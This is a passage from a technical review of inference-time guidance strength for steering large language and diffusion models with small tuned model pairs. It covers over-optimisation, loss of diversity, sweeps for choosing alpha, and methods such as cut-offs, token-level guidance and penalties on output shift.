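The last cause applies even when the log-ratio is accurate. A small model learns habits from tuning, such as refusing some requests, qualifying its claims or writing longer answers, and each may be useful up to a point. Because the log-ratio reflects how tuning strengthened these habits, multiplying it by a large α can strengthen them beyond that point.

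Suppose tuning raised the small model's chance of opening with a refusal from 2% to 4%, and the large model also starts at 2%. Steering then gives 4% at α = 1, 8% at α = 2, 26% at α = 4 and 86% at α = 8. Answers can lengthen in the same way, because steering also changes the probability of the end marker. If tuning halved the chance of stopping after each token, a model whose answers average 200 tokens would average about 400 at α = 1 and about 1,600 at α = 3.

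Liu and colleagues saw such habits carry over when they steered the 13B Llama 2 model with the 7B chat pair. On TruthfulQA, they listed the frequent words whose probability rose most. These included "provide", typically in "I cannot provide", and "personal", in "I don't have personal". Others came from phrases that qualified an answer, such as "depending on several factors", or corrected the question, such as "is a common myth". Corrections are useful on a test about misconceptions, but raising α makes the other phrases more common too.

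### Experiments that vary the strength

Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on the same benchmark. The share of truthful answers rose over the whole range, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. The researchers suggest that some tuning helps a model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer. That fits the scoring, because a refusal contains no false claims and so counts as truthful.

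At ordinary strength (α = 1), steering the 70B model only slightly reduced the share of informative answers, from 93.6% to 92.8%, while truthful answers rose from 60.0% to 92.3%. This is the only sweep described here in which a small pair steered a larger language model and the researchers measured something other than the pair's own reward. However, it covers a single benchmark and one chat model from 2023, and refusals count as truthful.

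Factual questions give a clearer test, because the answer is either right or wrong. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) applied best-of-n to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with a separate 8B reward model choosing among 2 to 48 answers. As the number of candidate answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward of the chosen answers climbed sharply. The reward model was as large as the model it judged, so over-optimisation doesn't require a small judge.

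*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the sweep of guidance strengths that works most like steering. It uses ARGS, in which the weight on the reward model's score corresponds to α. Qwen3 8B answered 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with unguided ones.

No problem appeared at a guidance strength of 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward kept rising, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%. That share includes ties, so the guided answers were worse in more than 60% of comparisons. Choosing the strength by reward alone would have led to one of the worst settings.

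Wang, Lin and colleagues distinguish over-optimisation from over-steering, in which the output degenerates and even the reward falls. That fall makes over-steering easier to notice than over-optimisation, which requires a second judge to detect.

They then repeated the sweep with a cap on the reward for each token. With a cap of 2, GPT-4's ratings did not decline even at the higher strengths, although the average reward was lower. At a strength of 2 with this cap, guidance can multiply a token's weight by at most e⁴, or about 55. The result suggests that a few tokens with very high rewards caused much of the damage, as D does in the four-token example.

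A plain cap fails to distinguish excellent responses from merely acceptable ones. The paper therefore works out the best reward when every reward must lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. This reward gives the maximum to every response above a quality threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold is the average quality that the guided model ends up with, because making a response more likely raises the average only if that response is better than average.

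In practice, the researchers use a smooth version of this rule and estimate the threshold separately for each prompt. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers at least as good as those from ordinary guidance in 59% to 75% of comparisons. Ties again count as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%, and the lower end of that range may reflect little real improvement.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's original score is the user's true preference. If the model scores a bad response above the threshold, the rule gives that response the maximum reward. The cap limits the damage from this mistake but does not correct it.

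In other settings, too, the best guidance strength was in the middle of the range tested. LLMdoctor's win rate peaked there, and every measure that Xie and colleagues tracked in image models rose and then fell. But with the single-model version of DeRa, Llama 3.1 8B was still improving on Arena-Hard at the highest strength tested, so a sweep can end before performance peaks.

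## Guidance strength in image and video models

Image generators use the same kind of guidance as steered language models, and researchers first studied the loss of variety at high guidance strength in image models. Recent work on images has also tested a range of α values while using a pair of small models to steer a larger one.

### How guidance works in an image model

A diffusion model is trained on images with random noise added, from a trace to enough to hide the image completely, and learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps. Flow models, a newer variant, instead predict a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each value in the noisy image should change. The starting noise differs each time, so one prompt can give many images.

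Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to make predictions both with a label and without one. At each step, the software combines the two:

guided prediction = prediction without label + w × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

At w = 1 the model uses the labelled prediction unchanged, and higher weights exaggerate the label's effect. (Ho and Salimans set this point at 0, so their weights are 1 lower.) The formula has the same form as the one for a language model steered by its own tuned version, with the labelled prediction as the expert and the unlabelled one as the reference.

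The match goes beyond the form. Up to a known factor, a noise prediction is the slope of the log-probability, meaning that it gives the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable. The difference between the two predictions is therefore the slope of a log-ratio:

log p(image | label) − log p(image) = log p(label | image) + constant

Raising w favours images whose label is easy to recognise, just as raising α favours text that tuning made more likely.

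Ho and Salimans note that the difference between the two predictions may not be the slope of any function, because both come from imperfect networks. In that case, no log-ratio corresponds exactly to the difference. A pair of small language models doesn't have this problem, because each model gives a probability for every token.

### The loss of variety

In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol guided image models with a separate classifier that estimated log p(label | image). Ho and Salimans recount that stronger guidance raised the Inception Score, which rewards images that are easy to classify, but made the images less varied. They found a similar trade-off without a classifier and illustrated it with three clusters of points, one for each class. Stronger guidance pushed each class away from the other two and concentrated most of its probability in a smaller region. Points near another class became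 rare, even though they were valid examples of their own class.

The trade-off persists in later models. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising w from 3.5 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered both the Vendi score and recall, a measure of how much of the range of real images a model covers. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) describes how a larger weight alters an image's layout and style and pushes different samples towards similar patterns. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to guidance concentrating probability on the most common kinds of image for a prompt.

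The effect also appears in models whose data take discrete values, as text does. In *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024), raising the guidance strength from 2 to 3 improved the Inception Score but worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance. The latter compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, so it penalises a lack of variety.

Combining several kinds of guidance with fixed weights can also reduce accuracy and diversity. In *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026) asked for images that met one condition or another. With equal, fixed weights, the model tended to blend the two, such as mixing red and yellow into orange. On coloured digits with mutually exclusive conditions, 77% of images met the request with fixed weights, compared with 98% when the weights depended on how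 likely each condition already was. As guidance strengthened from 1.0 to 2.5, entropy fell with fixed weights but stayed high with likelihood-dependent weights.

Averaging log-ratios for text can have the same effect. Suppose one expert quadruples the weight of "Dear" and cuts that of "Hey" to a quarter, a second expert does the reverse, and both raise the weight of "Hello" by half. At α = 1, their average leaves the weights of "Dear" and "Hey" unchanged and raises that of "Hello" by half, although each expert raised another word more.

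### Steering a large image model with a small pair

Xie and colleagues call their method AlignGraft. At every step, the expert, the reference and the large model receive the same noisy image, and the software computes

guided velocity = v_L + α (v_E − v_A)

where v_L, v_E and v_A are the velocities that the three models predict. (The paper writes w for α.) The target is the one used for text: the large model's probability of each finished image, multiplied by exp(αs). The models must share the compressed format in which they represent images, which plays the role of a shared vocabulary.

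Xie and colleagues prove that reweighting the large model's distribution of noisy images by the pair's ratio, raised to the power α, changes the velocity by exactly α times the difference, with the same α at every noise level. They also prove that the rule is exact for a single random step, which draws the next noisy image from a bell curve whose centre, but not width, depends on the velocity. The log-ratio of two bell curves of equal width is a straight line, so reweighting by it moves the large model's curve without changing its width. If the large model's curve for one value is centred on 0.50, the reference's on 0.40 and the expert's on 0.45, the guided curve at α = 2 is centred on 0.60.

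Neither result guarantees the right distribution of finished images. That would require weighting each noisy image by the average of exp(αs) over all the images that the large model might make from it. AlignGraft instead averages over the images that the small model might make, and it averages the ratio before raising it to the power α rather than after.

The order of averaging and raising to the power α matters when a noisy image could still turn out well or badly. Suppose it has two equally likely results, and tuning multiplied the probability of one by 1.5 and of the other by 0.5. The average ratio is 1, so AlignGraft gives the noisy image a weight of 1 at every α. At α = 3, the correct weight is (1.5³ + 0.5³)/2, or 1.75.

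*Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same gap and contrasts diffusion models with language models, which give an exact distribution for each next token. This contrast holds for a single token, but the token-by-token rule has much the same problem with complete responses.

### What the small pair transferred

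In the main experiments, the small pair, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) and a version of it tuned with reinforcement learning, steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion parameters). The table shows results at α = 2 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The tuned model, the expert, had been rewarded for this same score during training.

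| GenEval test | Reference | Expert | Large model | Steered large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Two objects | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Position | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Steering with a pair less than a third of the large model's size closed 88% of the gap between the large model and the expert. The expert alone still scored higher, so the case for steering here depends on the large model's better image quality, which Xie and colleagues illustrate with samples for this pair but don't measure.

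They report scores from HPS v2.1, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. They tested three model families. The two FLUX models are the same size, while in the Wan video family a pair of 1.3B models steered a 14B model.

| Family | α | Reference | Expert | Frozen model | Steered model | Share of the expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3 | 0.3003 | 0.3318 | 0.3072 | 0.3360 | 91% |
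| FLUX | 1 | 0.3087 | 0.3463 | 0.3051 | 0.3314 | 70% |
| Wan video | 1 | 0.2235 | 0.2778 | 0.2292 | 0.2839 | 101% |

The last column divides the frozen model's improvement from steering by the small model's improvement from tuning. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the gain from direct tuning steering recovers, because none of these comparisons includes a directly tuned version of the frozen model. In the Wan family, steering didn't reduce motion quality. The small Wan model was tuned with early stopping instead of a KL penalty, so the transfer doesn't seem to depend on the theory's exact conditions.

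*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that image preference scorers such as HPSv2 and ImageReward strongly favour images made with a large w, which tend to have saturated colours. Judges of text similarly tend to favour length. On three Stable Diffusion models, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) found that saturation rose steadily with constant guidance, while quality eventually declined. A pair that makes colours more vivid could therefore improve its score without making better images. This is less of a concern for GenEval, which tests content.

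### The best strength for AlignGraft

Xie and colleagues varied the guidance strength α from 0.5 to 8, or up to 5 for GenEval. The preference and composition scores peaked at around 2 to 4 and then fell. It is less clear whether the score for legible text inside images also fell, because the main text describes a rise and fall for every measure, but the graph's caption describes a rise to a plateau.

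The paper calls the decline over-optimisation, but one of the falling scores was PickScore, the preference score that the expert was trained to maximise. A fall in the pair's own reward is closer to what Wang, Lin and colleagues call over-steering. The appendix instead describes the measured reward continuing to rise while the images get worse. Both could happen at different strengths, with the images getting worse before the score falls.

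In the appendix's sample images, strong guidance exaggerated different features for each pair, giving gaudy, high-contrast colours with the PickScore pair and plain white backgrounds with the GenEval pair. A plain background probably makes objects easier to count and locate, which would explain why the GenEval pair learned to favour it.

If many prompts end up with white backgrounds, the images have also become more alike. The researchers generated four images for each GenEval prompt but reported no measure of diversity in the main text or appendix, so the sweep doesn't show how much variety was lost by the time the scores peaked.

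### Steering an image model with its own tuned version

The conversion between α and the KL penalty also holds for images. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives a KL penalty of β/α for a model steered by its own tuned version, as Liu, Guo and colleagues did for text. Jin, Qiu and colleagues checked this on a model that generates single numbers, with 70% of the probability clustered around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5. The reward was a tenth of the number, so the average rewards of the two clusters differed by only 0.5. The samples closely matched the theory.

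That example also shows how quickly a small difference in reward can remove variety as α increases. With their penalty of β = 0.3, the formula gives the higher cluster 70% of the probability at α = 1, 93% at α = 2 and 99% at α = 3.

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) uses the same rule to avoid the collapse that DPO can cause. Its method, preference-guided diffusion, tunes a model lightly and then amplifies the change with a large α.

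The researchers first tested guidance on points in eight clusters, four of them preferred. Long DPO training made the model's output collapse unevenly onto some of the clusters. They then used one DPO-tuned version to steer the untuned model at guidance strengths of α = 0, 1, 3, 5 and 10. At α = 3, much more of the output fell in the preferred clusters, and it remained varied. At very large values of α, the output collapsed again.

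On real images, Jiang and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion XL with versions of itself tuned for 300 to 2,000 steps. Preference scores rose until α was around 6 and then fell. The fall was smaller for versions tuned for fewer steps.

They also measured variety at different strengths, so this is the image experiment closest to the question of how α trades quality against diversity. For each of 25 prompts, they generated 40 images and averaged the embedding distance between pairs. With a well-chosen α, the images had higher rewards and more variety than those from ordinary DPO tuning, and they stayed closer to the untuned model's images. Larger values made images look less natural, and beyond some threshold the output became chaotic. Chaotic images can be far apart in an embedding, so a high variety score there might not mean useful variety.

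People also preferred the guided images. For each of 55 prompts, twenty participants saw images from six systems and chose one to three of them. They chose the guided model's image 45.5% of the time, versus 29.5% for ordinary DPO and 18.9% for the untuned model. Jiang and colleagues caution that visually striking images may have an advantage when people can choose several.

The result suggests that a lightly tuned pair at a high α might preserve more variety in text than a heavily tuned pair at α = 1. It doesn't establish this, because the model and its tuned version were the same size. Light tuning also produces small log-ratios, where errors may be large relative to the useful signal.

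### What carries over to language models

The best value of α varies, even between two experiments on the same image model. Lu and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion XL with a DPO version tuned on the same preference dataset, but they chose α = 0.75 based on their PickScore results, about an eighth of the value at which Jiang and colleagues found a peak. The most likely reason is the amount of tuning, although other settings differed too. Jiang and colleagues used about a twentieth of the learning rate in the original work on DPO for diffusion models, so the difference between their tuned and untuned models was probably much smaller and needed more amplification.

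Pairs with equal coefficients can also have unequal influence. Lu and colleagues combined five pairs, each with a coefficient of 1, and measured the size of the change each one contributed. The average ranged from 4.7 for a pair tuned on an image-quality reward to 26.3 for a safety pair.

Text and image models lose variety in only partly the same way. In text, a large α concentrates the probability of the next token, so some of the loss is visible at a single step. In an image model, guidance moves the bell curve for the next step but doesn't change its width. AlignGraft's experiments add no noise after the start, so all of the variety comes from the starting noise. Images become more alike only when guidance leads different starting points to similar results, and detecting this requires comparing finished images.

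Strong guidance can also leave an image model without a valid probability distribution, which can't happen when choosing a single token. A vocabulary is finite, so the guided probabilities can always be normalised to add up to 1. Image values are continuous, so the corresponding total can be infinite, and Lu and colleagues have to assume that it is finite. Suppose the large model and the reference both follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and tuning widened the expert's to 1.25. At α = 5, the guided curve is completely flat and can't be normalised. If tuning had instead narrowed the expert's variance to 0.8, guidance at α = 4 would narrow the large model's to 0.5, much as guidance can pass an expert's loss of variety on to a large language model.

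Jiang and colleagues tested a variant of their method that uses one model tuned on preferred images and another tuned on rejected ones. When they guided only the first 10 of 50 steps, the images beat the untuned model's on PickScore 70.2% of the time, compared with 79.1% when they guided every step. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, so guiding the first fifth of the steps produced about 70% of the gain. Early steps may be important in language models too, since tuned language models differ most from their untuned versions near the start of a response.

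As a shortcut, Jiang and colleagues took the change that tuning made to the model's weights, multiplied it by 6 and added it to the untuned model's weights. Averaged over six scores, the resulting model won 76.9% of comparisons with the untuned one, compared with 66.3% for the DPO version, and it needed no extra computation to generate images. This shortcut can't work with a smaller pair because the pair's weights have no counterparts in the larger model, so its predictions have to be added at every step.

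## Setting the strength and limiting the damage

An operator can avoid the decline at high α by running one sweep of α over sample prompts to find where the decline begins, then staying below that point. Several other methods change where or how the guidance acts so that a high α does less harm. Each adds its own settings, so the sweep is still necessary.

### Choosing α with a sweep

1. Collect prompts like the ones users will send, and set some aside for a final check.
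2. Generate several answers per prompt at each value of α, for example 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Also generate answers from the expert alone, as a second baseline.
3. Have a judge that played no part in training or steering compare the answers with unsteered ones.
4. At each α, count the distinct meanings among the answers to each prompt, and measure the KL divergence from the large model.
5. Choose α from the resulting curves and test it once on the prompts set aside.

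Measuring the KL divergence takes little extra computation because the software already has the large model's probabilities and the guided ones at every step. It can calculate the divergence for each token, sum over the response and average over responses. The guided model must have generated these responses at the α being measured.

The judge should also be trained on different data than the pair was. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, one baseline steered a 3B Llama model with its own DPO-tuned version at a strength of 4. A reward model trained on the same preference dataset scored the steered answers 10.03 on average, compared with 8.45 for the DPO model alone. Human raters judged the two about equal, with Elo ratings of 1513 and 1524.

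Small samples can mislead too. With 100 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, and with 1,000 prompts the margin is about 3 points. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) recommends tuning its guidance method on 100 examples, which takes about half an hour for six settings. With one pair of models, this method scored 31% on 100 arithmetic problems, compared with 27% for an earlier method, but both scored 29% on the full test set.

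A sensible rule is to take the smallest α whose win rate can't be distinguished from the highest. Suppose win rates are 58%, 63% and 64% at α = 0.5, 1 and 2, and ten answers to a prompt contain on average 5.5, 4.5 and 3 distinct meanings. Going from α = 1 to 2 then loses a third of the distinct meanings and raises the win rate by only one point, which may be noise.

### Why the chosen value doesn't carry over

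A new pair has log-ratios on a different scale, so the old α may be far too strong or too weak for it. Most steering experiments use an α of around 1, but the baseline just described worked best at 4, probably because it was only lightly tuned.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters. Its method, explained below, steers a model away from its own unfinished predictions. With the strength fixed at 0.5, subtracting the prediction made after the first round of computation moved the output distribution about five times as far as subtracting the one made after the sixth.

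The more strongly the large model favours one token over another, the higher α must be to overcome that preference. In the earlier example, the large model gave one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and the pair's log-ratio was higher by 1 for the less likely token. The two became equally likely at α = 4.6. If the large model had given them 0.60 and 0.40, they would have become equally likely at α = 0.41.

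The best strength also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues chose a strength of 0.5 for multiple-choice questions, where the model only scores fixed answers. They chose 0.2 or 0.3 for writing short answers and code, where an early mistake affects everything after it.

However, some apparent differences between tasks are only noise. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, Zheng and Li (2026) steered Qwen3 8B away from predictions made without the most recent token. Arithmetic accuracy was highest at a strength of 0.4 and programming accuracy at 0.1. But arithmetic accuracy varied only from 90.4% to 91.1% across strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, which is less than the standard error of 0.8 points.

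For a new pair, the α that produces the same KL divergence as the old setting is probably a better starting point than the old α. Matching the KL divergence corrects for the scale of the log-ratio but not for its accuracy, so the operator still has to run the sweep.

### Restricting guidance to plausible tokens

Strong guidance does much of its damage through tokens with low probabilities and unreliable log-ratios. The oldest remedy is to exclude them. Contrastive decoding, introduced in 2022, amplifies the difference between a strong model and a weak one:

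log p_strong + α (log p_strong − log p_weak)

The standard version, as Zheng and Li describe it, then removes every token whose probability under the strong model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

In the four-token example, the large model gives A a probability of 0.50 and D a probability of 0.05, which is one-tenth of A's. D therefore just meets a cut-off of 0.1, but a cut-off of 0.2 removes it. The table shows the effect at α = 4 if people dislike D and rate it −0.5.

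| | A | B | C | D | Average quality | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.72 | −0.09 | 0.63 |
| Cut-off of 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The cut-off restores quality but reduces variety, because strong guidance now puts nearly all the probability on B. The cut-off restricts which tokens can be chosen but doesn't limit how much probability one of them can get.

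A cut-off also can't make a poor contrast useful. When Zheng and Li tested standard contrastive decoding on Qwen3 8B, with Qwen3 0.6B as the weak model, accuracy on a programming test fell from 63.4% to 53.7%.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding*, from 2025, relies heavily on the cut-off and needs no α. It considers every token to which the tuned model assigns at least 0.1 times its top probability, and picks the one with the highest log-ratio. Steering with an unlimited α would pick the same token from that set. In tests on a 3B Llama model, the reward peaked at cut-offs between about 0.1 and 0.2.

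GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to ordinary DPO answers in 71.5% of comparisons for OLMo 2 7B and 75.2% for the 13B version. It preferred them to answers from log-ratio steering without the cut-off in 58.1% and 55.8% of comparisons, respectively. On the 3B Llama model, human raters preferred the method's answers to ordinary DPO answers 58.7% of the time.

The paper also shows where the method is weaker:

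- Most of the tests trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers tuned all the weights of 1B and 3B Llama models, the advantage shrank, and on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness ordinary steering won 65% to 70% of comparisons.
- With only 1% of one preference dataset for training, the method scored lower than choosing the better of two samples. With 5% or more, it scored higher.
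- Replacing the proper reference with an unrelated 1B or 3B chat model gave lower rewards than using no contrast at all on one dataset. A cut-off doesn't remove the need to subtract the model that the expert started from.

The method runs two models for every token, which halves the speed on one GPU, about the same slowdown as ordinary steering with a pair of that size. It always picks the top-ranked token, so repeated answers to a prompt are identical. Because the tuned model writes the text, the experiments don't show how well a small pair would steer a larger model.

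Mitchell and colleagues tested a filter with a small pair of expert and reference models. It limits p_L/p_A, the factor by which steering at α = 1 multiplies the expert's probabilities. This ratio can become huge when the reference assigns a token a very low probability. The filter finds the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities under the expert add up to at least a chosen threshold. It sets the ratio to 1 for all other tokens, so they keep the expert's relative probabilities instead of dropping to zero.

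| Share kept | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the filter as a mild improvement, but it reduced factual errors only at 0.95. If this test used 256 prompts, like the paper's others, the gain is about three fewer errors, and even the increase in errors at 0.9 might be chance. A stricter filter could do harm, though. If the small expert gives the right answer a probability of only 3%, the filter may stop the large model from raising that probability, which was the reason for adding the large model.

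The test also used α = 1, where extreme weights are less of a problem than at high α. For strong guidance, a cut-off based on the large model's own probabilities may work better. However, a pretrained model may rarely start answering a question, so a strict cut-off could remove the openings that the pair is supposed to promote.

### Guiding only at some tokens

Another approach leaves most of the large model's tokens unchanged. Gan and colleagues start from an earlier method called Nudging, which takes the next token from a small tuned model when the large model's top probability is below 0.4. Nudging doesn't subtract a reference from the small model.

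In tests on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, Nudging's results depended heavily on the guide. Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model, solved 11% of a sample of arithmetic problems by itself. A Qwen guide raised this to 27%, while small Llama and Gemma guides raised it to 58% and 59%. On TruthfulQA, every guide lowered the same model's score, from 58% unsteered to between 45% and 51%.

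Pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to score lower, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad token leaves the large model uncertain about what comes next, which triggers more interventions. They treat intervention on more than about 20% of tokens as a warning sign. An operator can check this rate on a small sample without a judge. Capping the rate at 15% lowered arithmetic scores for all four pairs tested, because the cap blocked good suggestions along with bad ones.

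Their own method, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions instead of taking the guide's choice outright. The guide's share of the mixture is

q / (p + q) + 0.1 × p_L(guide's top token), with a maximum of 1

where p and q are the top probabilities of the large model and the guide. If the large model's top probability is 0.3 and the guide's is 0.6, the guide gets about two-thirds of the weight. Averaging has a built-in safeguard, because no token can end up with a higher probability than the more favourable of the two models gave it. Adding log-ratios has no such limit.

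On the full test sets, BlendIn scored only 0 to 2 points above Nudging, which is within the margin of error. On the TruthfulQA sample, Llama still scored at most 51% with BlendIn, compared with 58% unsteered. The results for different settings are also hard to trust, because the same model pair at the default settings scores 29% on arithmetic in one table and 12% in another.

Gan and colleagues guide where the large model is uncertain. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, look at the guide's confidence instead. Their guide is a tiny model with 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token the large model proposes. They found that it was close to undecided on most tokens, yet earlier methods let it intervene everywhere. Their method, TUSA, gives each proposed token a score:

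score = (log 2 − entropy of the accept-or-reject decision) × rarity of the word

The first factor is zero when the guide is evenly split, 0.02 when it is 60% confident and 0.37 when it is 90% confident. The rarity factor gives little weight to common words such as "the". TUSA applies the guide only when the score exceeds a multiple of the score's recent average.

In tests on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, TUSA skipped about half of the interventions. Against constant guidance, it won more comparisons than it lost, by a margin of 4.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 5.6% on another set of general instructions. On three safety datasets, it also beat guidance applied to the same number of randomly chosen tokens by 6% to 12%, so the choice of tokens mattered. Most of the improvement disappeared without the rarity factor.

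Some of the gain may come simply from guiding less. On the safety datasets, the three Mistral models were more helpful with TUSA than with constant guidance in all nine tests, but less harmless in eight. Lowering the guidance strength would probably shift the balance the same way. The threshold also moves with the recent average, so a guide with high uncertainty throughout will still intervene when its uncertainty is lowest.

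The amount of extra computation depends on which model's confidence controls the guidance. If it is the large model's, the software can skip the small models at confident positions and have them process the skipped tokens later in a single pass. If it is the small models', they have to run before the software can determine whether to use them. Zhu and colleagues measured about the same speed with TUSA as with constant guidance.

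Neither paper measured how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. Guiding only where the large model is uncertain would protect facts it is sure of, but could be a poor way to protect variety. Its answers diverge at those uncertain positions, and the guidance would push them in one direction.

### Varying the strength from token to token

Instead of switching guidance on and off, the software can adjust α gradually. Liu and colleagues did this with looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before predicting each token. Their method, LoopCD, treats the prediction after the first loop as a weak model and the final prediction as a strong one:

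z_final + ω (z_final − z_first)

They first tested a fixed strength ω. Small values helped, but larger ones reduced Ouro 1.4B's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic by 8 points at ω = 0.8 and by 20 points at ω = 1.0. On a programming test, the losses were 10 and 22 points. These tests used no preference tuning or separate small model, so even guidance from a model's own predictions can do harm when it is amplified too much.

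The token-by-token rule is

ω = ω_max × [1 − (p_1 − p_2)]

where p_1 and p_2 are the two highest probabilities in the final prediction. When these are 0.90 and 0.05, guidance acts at 15% of its maximum strength. When they are 0.40 and 0.35, it acts at 95%.

On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the rule improved on a well-chosen fixed strength only slightly:

| Model | Unguided, AIME 2024 | Fixed strength, AIME 2024 | Token-by-token, AIME 2024 | Average gain, fixed | Average gain, token-by-token |
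|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 50.8% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 6.7 | 7.3 |

Its main advantage is that it is less sensitive to a badly chosen setting. Accuracy stayed above the unguided level for maximum strengths between 0.5 and 1.0, a range in which fixed guidance was too strong. The maximum still needs tuning, and the values Liu and colleagues chose ranged from 0.25 to 1.5 depending on the model and task.

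Some of Liu and colleagues' results conflict with their argument that strong guidance should be concentrated on close decisions. They divided the questions in a multiple-choice science test into fifths by the model's confidence. On Ouro 1.4B's least confident fifth, raising a fixed strength from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the gain from 6.4 points to 3.9. The token-by-token rule keeps the strength near its maximum on these questions, so it may protect confident tokens but still guide uncertain ones too strongly.

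Another of their experiments may help more with preserving variety. They split the difference between the two predictions into a part proportional to the final logits, which acts like a temperature change, and a remainder that changes the ranking of the options. On a sentence-completion test, the remainder alone raised Ouro 1.4B's accuracy by 1.72 points, compared with 0.76 for the whole difference. On the science test, keeping the temperature part did no harm and allowed a similar gain at a lower strength.

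Tuning can leave a similar temperature effect in a pair's log-ratio. Removing it might preserve some diversity with little loss of quality, but Liu and colleagues did not try this with a pair or measure diversity.

They do report one indirect sign that guidance can broaden a model's attempts. For a looped version of Qwen3 4B on AIME 2024, guidance lowered the share of correct solutions from 64.8% to 61.9%. But it raised the chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct from 82.9% to 86.2%, or about one more problem out of 30.

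The rule would add almost no computation to steering with a small pair, since the software already has the large model's probabilities. LoopCD itself needed between 1% and 31% more computation per token.

### Penalising the shift in the output

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MISVO, a method that limits how far guidance can move the output distribution. MISVO steers the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, rather than the logits themselves. For each prompt, it generates a batch of responses, scores them with a reward function, and adjusts a vector that it adds to the hidden state at each position. A penalty discourages vectors that would change the token probabilities a lot.

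The penalty uses an approximation to the KL divergence that also holds for steering with a small pair:

KL ≈ ½ × variance of the change in the logits

The variance is calculated under the unsteered model's probabilities. For a pair, the logits change by α times the log-ratio, so the approximation becomes ½α² Var(s). In the four-token example, this gives 0.24 nats at α = 1, close to the true 0.26. At α = 4 it gives 3.8, about twice the true value, so the approximation is accurate only for fairly weak guidance.

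Entesari and colleagues compared several versions of the method on 100 prompts with a 1.2B model. They measured the KL divergence on text from the unsteered model, so their measurement leaves out the effect of steering on later context.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Same steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on a direct estimate of KL | 8.49 | 120.1 |
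| Penalty on the size of the vectors | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 samples | 8.89 | not measured |

The penalty cut the divergence by about 70%, to 47.5 nats, without lowering the reward. That is still about ten times the upper bound given earlier for best-of-n, which is 4.6 nats with 256 samples.

The rewards have two weaknesses as evidence of quality. On the preference task, the reward model that guided the search also scored the results. On the programming task, the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and the method kept the response that passed the most, so the scores come from a search that could check its answers. The paper's diversity score counts repeated phrases within one response, so it doesn't show whether separate responses resemble each other.

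The search takes a lot of compute because it generates 256 responses per prompt for the smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones. It also needs more memory than the methods it was compared with.

With a small pair, an operator doesn't need this search to penalise the shift, because lowering α already does so. The variance formula could still help spread the shift more evenly. The software could hold each token's divergence to about k nats by capping α at √(2k / Var(s)) for that token. With k = 0.1, the cap in the four-token example would be about 0.65. None of the experiments above tested such a cap.

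### How the methods compare

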